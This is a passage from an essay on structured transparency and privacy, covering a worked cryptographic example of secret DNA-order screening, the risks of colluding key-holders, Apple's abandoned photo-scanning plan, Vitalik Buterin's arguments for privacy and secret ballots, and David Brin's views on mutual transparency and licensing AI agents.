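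A later commenter on the essay suggests that people may not have to choose between transparency and privacy, because complete privacy, combined with the ability to prove any single fact about oneself, might let them cooperate as well as complete openness would. In 1993 Eric Hughes defined privacy as selective disclosure, but a person who chooses what to disclose can also lie. Newer cryptography lets others check the disclosed fact without seeing anything else.

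### Revealing only the answer

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of such arrangements. A system has structured transparency if it enforces rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can indicate that a suitcase is safe without revealing what is inside. A surveillance video, by contrast, shows everyone who was in the street, even if the viewer only needs to know whether one suspect was there. Eric Drexler, whose self-copying machines had worried the Extropians, proposed the name "structured transparency".

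An invented example shows how a computer can do the dog's job. Suppose companies that make DNA to order want to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Customers do not want to reveal their research, and the keepers of the list do not want to publish it because it could help someone make a weapon. Two independent organisations each hold a secret key, here 2 and 5. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

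1. A public rule turns each DNA sequence into a number. One dangerous sequence becomes 3. The key-holders scramble it by raising it to the power 2 × 5, and 3¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 8. The list contains only the 8.
2. A customer orders the same sequence, so the company also gets 3. It picks a random secret number, 4, computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12, and sends the 12 to the first key-holder.
3. The first key-holder computes 12² = 144, which leaves 6. The second computes 6⁵ = 7,776, which leaves 2, and returns it to the company.
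4. The company removes its own scrambling by computing 2³ = 8. The power 3 undoes the power 4 because 3 × 4 leaves 1 when divided by 11, and powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps.
5. The company sends the 8 to the keepers of the list, who find it there and report a match. A harmless sequence that had become 4 would have come out as 6, which is not on the list.

The key-holders see only 12, 6 and 2, and can learn nothing about the order from them because the company chose its secret number at random. The company never sees the list. Someone who stole the list could not test guesses against it without asking both key-holders, who would notice thousands of requests. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can work out the keys. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, screens DNA orders with a more elaborate version of this method.

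This system can recognise a forbidden weapon without teaching anyone how to make it, unlike Bostrom's citizen panels or the laboratory workers on LessWrong. A person still has to investigate any match, since the customer may be developing a vaccine.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, and the example covers only some of them. Input privacy hides the order from the computers that process it, and output privacy prevents anyone from inferring the order from the answer. Input verification checks where the data came from, and output verification checks that the computers did the right calculation. Flow governance decides who can change the rules. In the example, a change requires both key-holders.

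*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same framework to AI oversight. For instance, an inspector might want to test whether a company's model explains how to make a dangerous germ. The inspector would want to hide the questions, which contain hazardous knowledge, and the company would want to hide its model. Computing on encrypted inputs could in principle reveal only the score, but would be extremely slow for a large model.

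### What the keys cannot guarantee

If both key-holders colluded with the keepers of the list, they could scramble every known gene and look up what each customer had ordered. Adding key-holders makes collusion harder but makes the system easier to block. The table assumes three key-holders whose failures are independent. Each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when the police need an answer.

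| Rule | Chance that corrupt key-holders can abuse the system | Chance that it fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one key-holder is enough | 27 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8 percent | 0.7 percent |
| All three must agree | 0.1 percent | 14 percent |

If one government can threaten all three key-holders, their failures are not independent, and a 10 percent chance that the government turns bad means a 10 percent chance of abuse under every rule. To prevent this, the key-holders would have to live in countries whose governments do not take orders from one another. Those governments would then have to cooperate quickly in an emergency, and Bostrom doubted that they could do so reliably.

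The system also relies on the information it receives. An attacker can split a dangerous sequence into pieces too short to recognise, order them from several companies and join them himself. He can also buy a machine that makes DNA and never submit an order. A digital signature can prove which machine produced a record, but not that nobody used another machine. This problem matters less with a compulsory camera, though a camera cannot record what happens behind a curtain.

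Someone can also change what the system looks for. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with an encrypted list of known images of child abuse before uploading them to its online storage. Apple would learn of matches only after an account had about 30, and the list would contain only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had identified. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add political images, and that users would not be able to tell if it had, because the list was encrypted. Within two weeks, programmers had also made harmless pictures that Apple's method matched to different ones. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

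Trask and colleagues argue that the new tools let small outside organisations audit information they cannot see, which reduces the old problem of who watches the watchers. An auditor could check, for example, that every entry on the list carries signatures from two child-safety organisations. But the auditor cannot stop a parliament from changing the law on what those organisations must sign. Trask and colleagues ask "ideal for whom?" of any supposedly ideal arrangement, and accept that people with bad aims can use these tools too.

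A correct answer can still reveal private information. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, in *B-Privacy* (2025), studied organisations whose members have votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own. They found that publishing the totals often revealed how people had voted, even with secret ballots. If four members hold 500, 300, 120 and 7 tokens and the total in favour is 507, only the members with 500 and 7 tokens can have voted yes. A surveillance system that published the number of alerts from each street might expose people in a similar way.

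If Bostrom's tags analysed their own pictures and sent only alerts, officers would see very little of most people's lives. With the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a person would be on an officer's screen for about ten minutes every 27 years. That is a much smaller loss of privacy than being visible to everyone all the time, as proposed on LessWrong. But everyone would still wear a camera, and a government that controlled the software could make the cameras send all their pictures.

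### Why Vitalik Buterin changed his mind

Buterin gave up a view close to Brin's before Bostrom published his paper. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Shifts Stance on Privacy* dates the announcement to May 2018, eighteen months earlier. In the statement, reproduced in moera-blog's *Vitalik Buterin on privacy*, Buterin recalls thinking that in a well-run society "it's probably optimal that everyone sees everything". He had thought ordinary people needed privacy technology mainly to get around silly rules, such as a ban on sleeping in an office, and to keep the government from being the only one that could see.

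His reading and experience since then persuaded him that people would need some privacy even in a perfectly equal and fair society. He had learned from work on signalling by Robin Hanson and others how much of life people spend trying to impress one another, and he came to see privacy as a place where people could do what made them happy without considering how it looked. He had also learned how many ways a law-abiding person can make somebody else miserable, and how often social pressure punishes the wrong people. He mentioned internet mobs that had got people fired for their political views.

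These reasons count against Brin's open city even if it works as planned, whereas Dai's and Bruce Schneier's objections apply only if it doesn't. Citizens who can watch the police still have nowhere to stop performing for their neighbours. Brin replies that neighbours will learn to look away. Buterin once found the general picture attractive but stopped believing that people would behave well enough.

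Vitalik Buterin names Brin's book in his essay "Why I support privacy", published on 14 April 2025. Shittu, in *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Stronger Privacy in Web3, Citing Rising Data Risks*, reports that Buterin thought views like Brin's had aged poorly. Buterin argued that they had depended on the hope that governments in much of the world would remain well-intentioned and that the public would keep becoming more tolerant. He described how a stranger had filmed him using his laptop in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and how the video had spread online. He admitted that few people are as famous as he is. But anyone can suddenly attract attention, and software can now search years of old recordings when that happens.

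Buterin also rejected the compromise in which only the police can read messages, because the companies holding the data vary in quality, insiders sell it and hackers steal it. Two Twitter employees, for instance, had passed information about Saudi dissidents to the Saudi government. A trustworthy government may also lose power to a bad one, which inherits everything its predecessor stored. Officials complain that encryption is making criminals invisible, but Buterin pointed out that for most of history nobody recorded private conversations. Bostrom could answer that the people having those conversations did not have the means to make a plague.

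### Votes, bribes and secrecy

Buterin's most original argument is that many institutions stop working if people can prove what they did. He estimates that each voter in an election of N people has roughly a 1/N chance of deciding the result, so she gains little from voting well, whereas a bribe or a threat affects her directly.

Suppose there are 10,000 voters, and the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each. By this rule, a vote for that candidate is worth only 10 cents to the person who casts it, so a purely selfish voter will sell it for $5. A buyer needs 5,001 votes, which cost $25,005, and the voters together lose $10 million. With a secret ballot, the voter can take the $5 and vote as she likes, so the buyer has no reason to pay.

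He extends this to bargaining in general. If three people dividing $300 by majority vote agree on $100 each, two of them can do better by taking $150 each and leaving the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of the pair $200 and keep $100. Whatever the division, some pair can do better, so economists say the game has an empty core. Secrecy helps because these coalitions are hard to form when members cannot check whether their partners kept the bargain.

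Buterin applied the same reasoning to judges, officials who award contracts or decide immigration cases, and people who buy supplies for companies. He also applied it to research and culture. In a passage that Baranowski reproduces in *privacy helps control mimetic desire*, Buterin writes that intellectual work partly determines what counts as good for society, so nobody can design an exact reward for it in advance. He adds that it depends on people who want to get things right, and that outside pressure can easily push them off course.

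The argument is much stronger for voters than for officials. A voter answers to nobody for her vote, but a judge or a purchasing manager acts for other people, who need a way to find out whether he is taking bribes. After a 1970 law, the US House of Representatives began recording how each member voted in many amendment votes that had previously been anonymous. Constituents could then see how their representatives had voted, but so could lobbyists who wanted to know whether they had got what they paid for. Secret votes would prevent both groups from checking on a corrupt representative. Many courts compromise by publishing the judgment and keeping the judges' discussions private.

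None of this stops a laboratory attacker. To guard against catastrophe, Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that defend people against threats such as germs and computer attacks, without giving anyone more power over others. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a disaster such as human extinction from artificial intelligence at about 8 or 9 percent. But he also feared that the obvious remedy, putting a single powerful organisation in control of the technology, could create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". Bostrom worries about both outcomes, but he is more willing than Buterin to risk inescapable control in order to prevent catastrophe.

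Buterin does not oppose all surveillance. In 2018 he called it pretty unavoidable in physical space, and according to CriptoNoticias his 2025 essay draws on David Friedman's idea of a world with strong digital privacy and physical transparency. There, cameras could film the scientist at three in the morning, as the LessWrong author wants, but nobody could find out that he had read about the virus. Whether physical surveillance would be enough depends on how much of the dangerous work requires a laboratory.

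He also likes tools that are close to structured transparency. One, called Privacy Pools, deals with stolen digital money. If 1,000 people make identical deposits and three came from thefts, an honest user can prove that hers is one of the other 997 without revealing which, while a thief cannot. Somebody still has to decide which deposits belong on the list of thefts, and that person could add a dissident's deposit.

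In *Getting Serious About Ethereum Privacy*, Buterin (2025) told a Berlin audience in June 2025 that some computations on encrypted data need a committee that can decrypt the result, which he called "scary in its own way". He hoped that programmers would eventually be able to scramble a whole program so that it could run without a committee and without revealing its secrets. Committee members could then no longer collude, but people would still have to trust whoever decided what the program does. He also warned that officials can imprison or torture people until they hand over their secret number, which may expose everything they have ever done with it. His own private payments took about five clicks and a 30-second wait, and the software sometimes broke.

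In September 2025 Buterin argued that people should be able to check how the digital systems they rely on work, including those in healthcare, government and their own devices, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin says blockchain privacy is critical to humanity's future*. If street cameras met this standard, residents could confirm that a camera reports only violence, without being able to watch its footage. That would give them some of the oversight Brin wanted over the police control room and still leave passers-by some privacy.

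### Brin on small attackers and artificial intelligence

Brin still supports mutual transparency. In an undated Foresight Institute seminar, *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, he discussed what he calls "small kills all", the possibility that technology will let a small group do massive damage to society. He said he had often raised it with American security agencies. He also reported that Chinese intellectuals use it to justify central control, arguing that only a central authority can find the dangerous people in time.

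Brin answered, according to James Risberg's summary, that such states are stable but "stupid", a word that covered authoritarian control, human rights violations and lack of privacy. He preferred a society in which people hold one another to account, and claimed that 90 percent of a society's ways of detecting errors work between equals, a number that looks like a guess. His argument has some force against Bostrom, since police who are punished for bad news may fail to notice that their software is missing plots. But criticism usually corrects a mistake after somebody has seen its results, which is too late if the first mistake kills everyone.

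Brin also admitted that if the public exposed the elites, 51 percent might still vote to oppress the other 49. He wanted a culture in which nosiness is the least popular behaviour, so that everyone sides with the person who says "mind your own business". This would protect eccentrics, but it fits badly with the plan on LessWrong, which requires people to notice that a colleague has become moody and is working late. Neighbours who look away from harmless people will also look away from an attacker until he does something visibly dangerous.

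Paying people to report danger might overcome some of this reluctance. On his blog, Brin welcomed a proposal to give cash rewards to whistleblowers who expose bad science, and said he had pushed for such measures since his 1998 book. Rewards are most useful where colleagues already understand the work. They might also attract false accusations, so somebody would have to check the reports.

Artificial intelligence now takes up much of Brin's attention. In *AIlien Minds*, published in March 2026, Brin (2026) explains that he issues updates almost monthly because the subject changes so fast. He does not expect a pause in research to solve the problem. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he praises the agreement that geneticists reached at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to halt some experiments until they had safety rules. He thinks it worked because the important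 researchers were few, mature and known to one another, and he thinks none of those conditions holds for artificial intelligence.

Instead he wants to make the machines accountable. In March 2026 he told Alan Shimel, in Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), that the law should require a unique digital licence for every AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. He complained that today's systems are "amorphous". If thousands of copies of a program are running, a victim may not be able to tell which one cheated her, so nobody can punish it or avoid it next time. He also wanted "white hat" programs to fight malicious ones on people's behalf.

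This is mutual transparency for a single domain, with programs monitoring other programs, and it could intrude on people's privacy less than cameras would. An agent that reads its owner's letters and pays her bills would still leave a record of her life. If the licence hid her name until a court asked for it, she would have roughly the protection that structured transparency offers. The harder problem is that a criminal can run an unlicensed copy of a freely available model on his own computers. Banks and websites could hinder fraud by refusing to deal with it, but they could not stop it from explaining to him how to make a virus.
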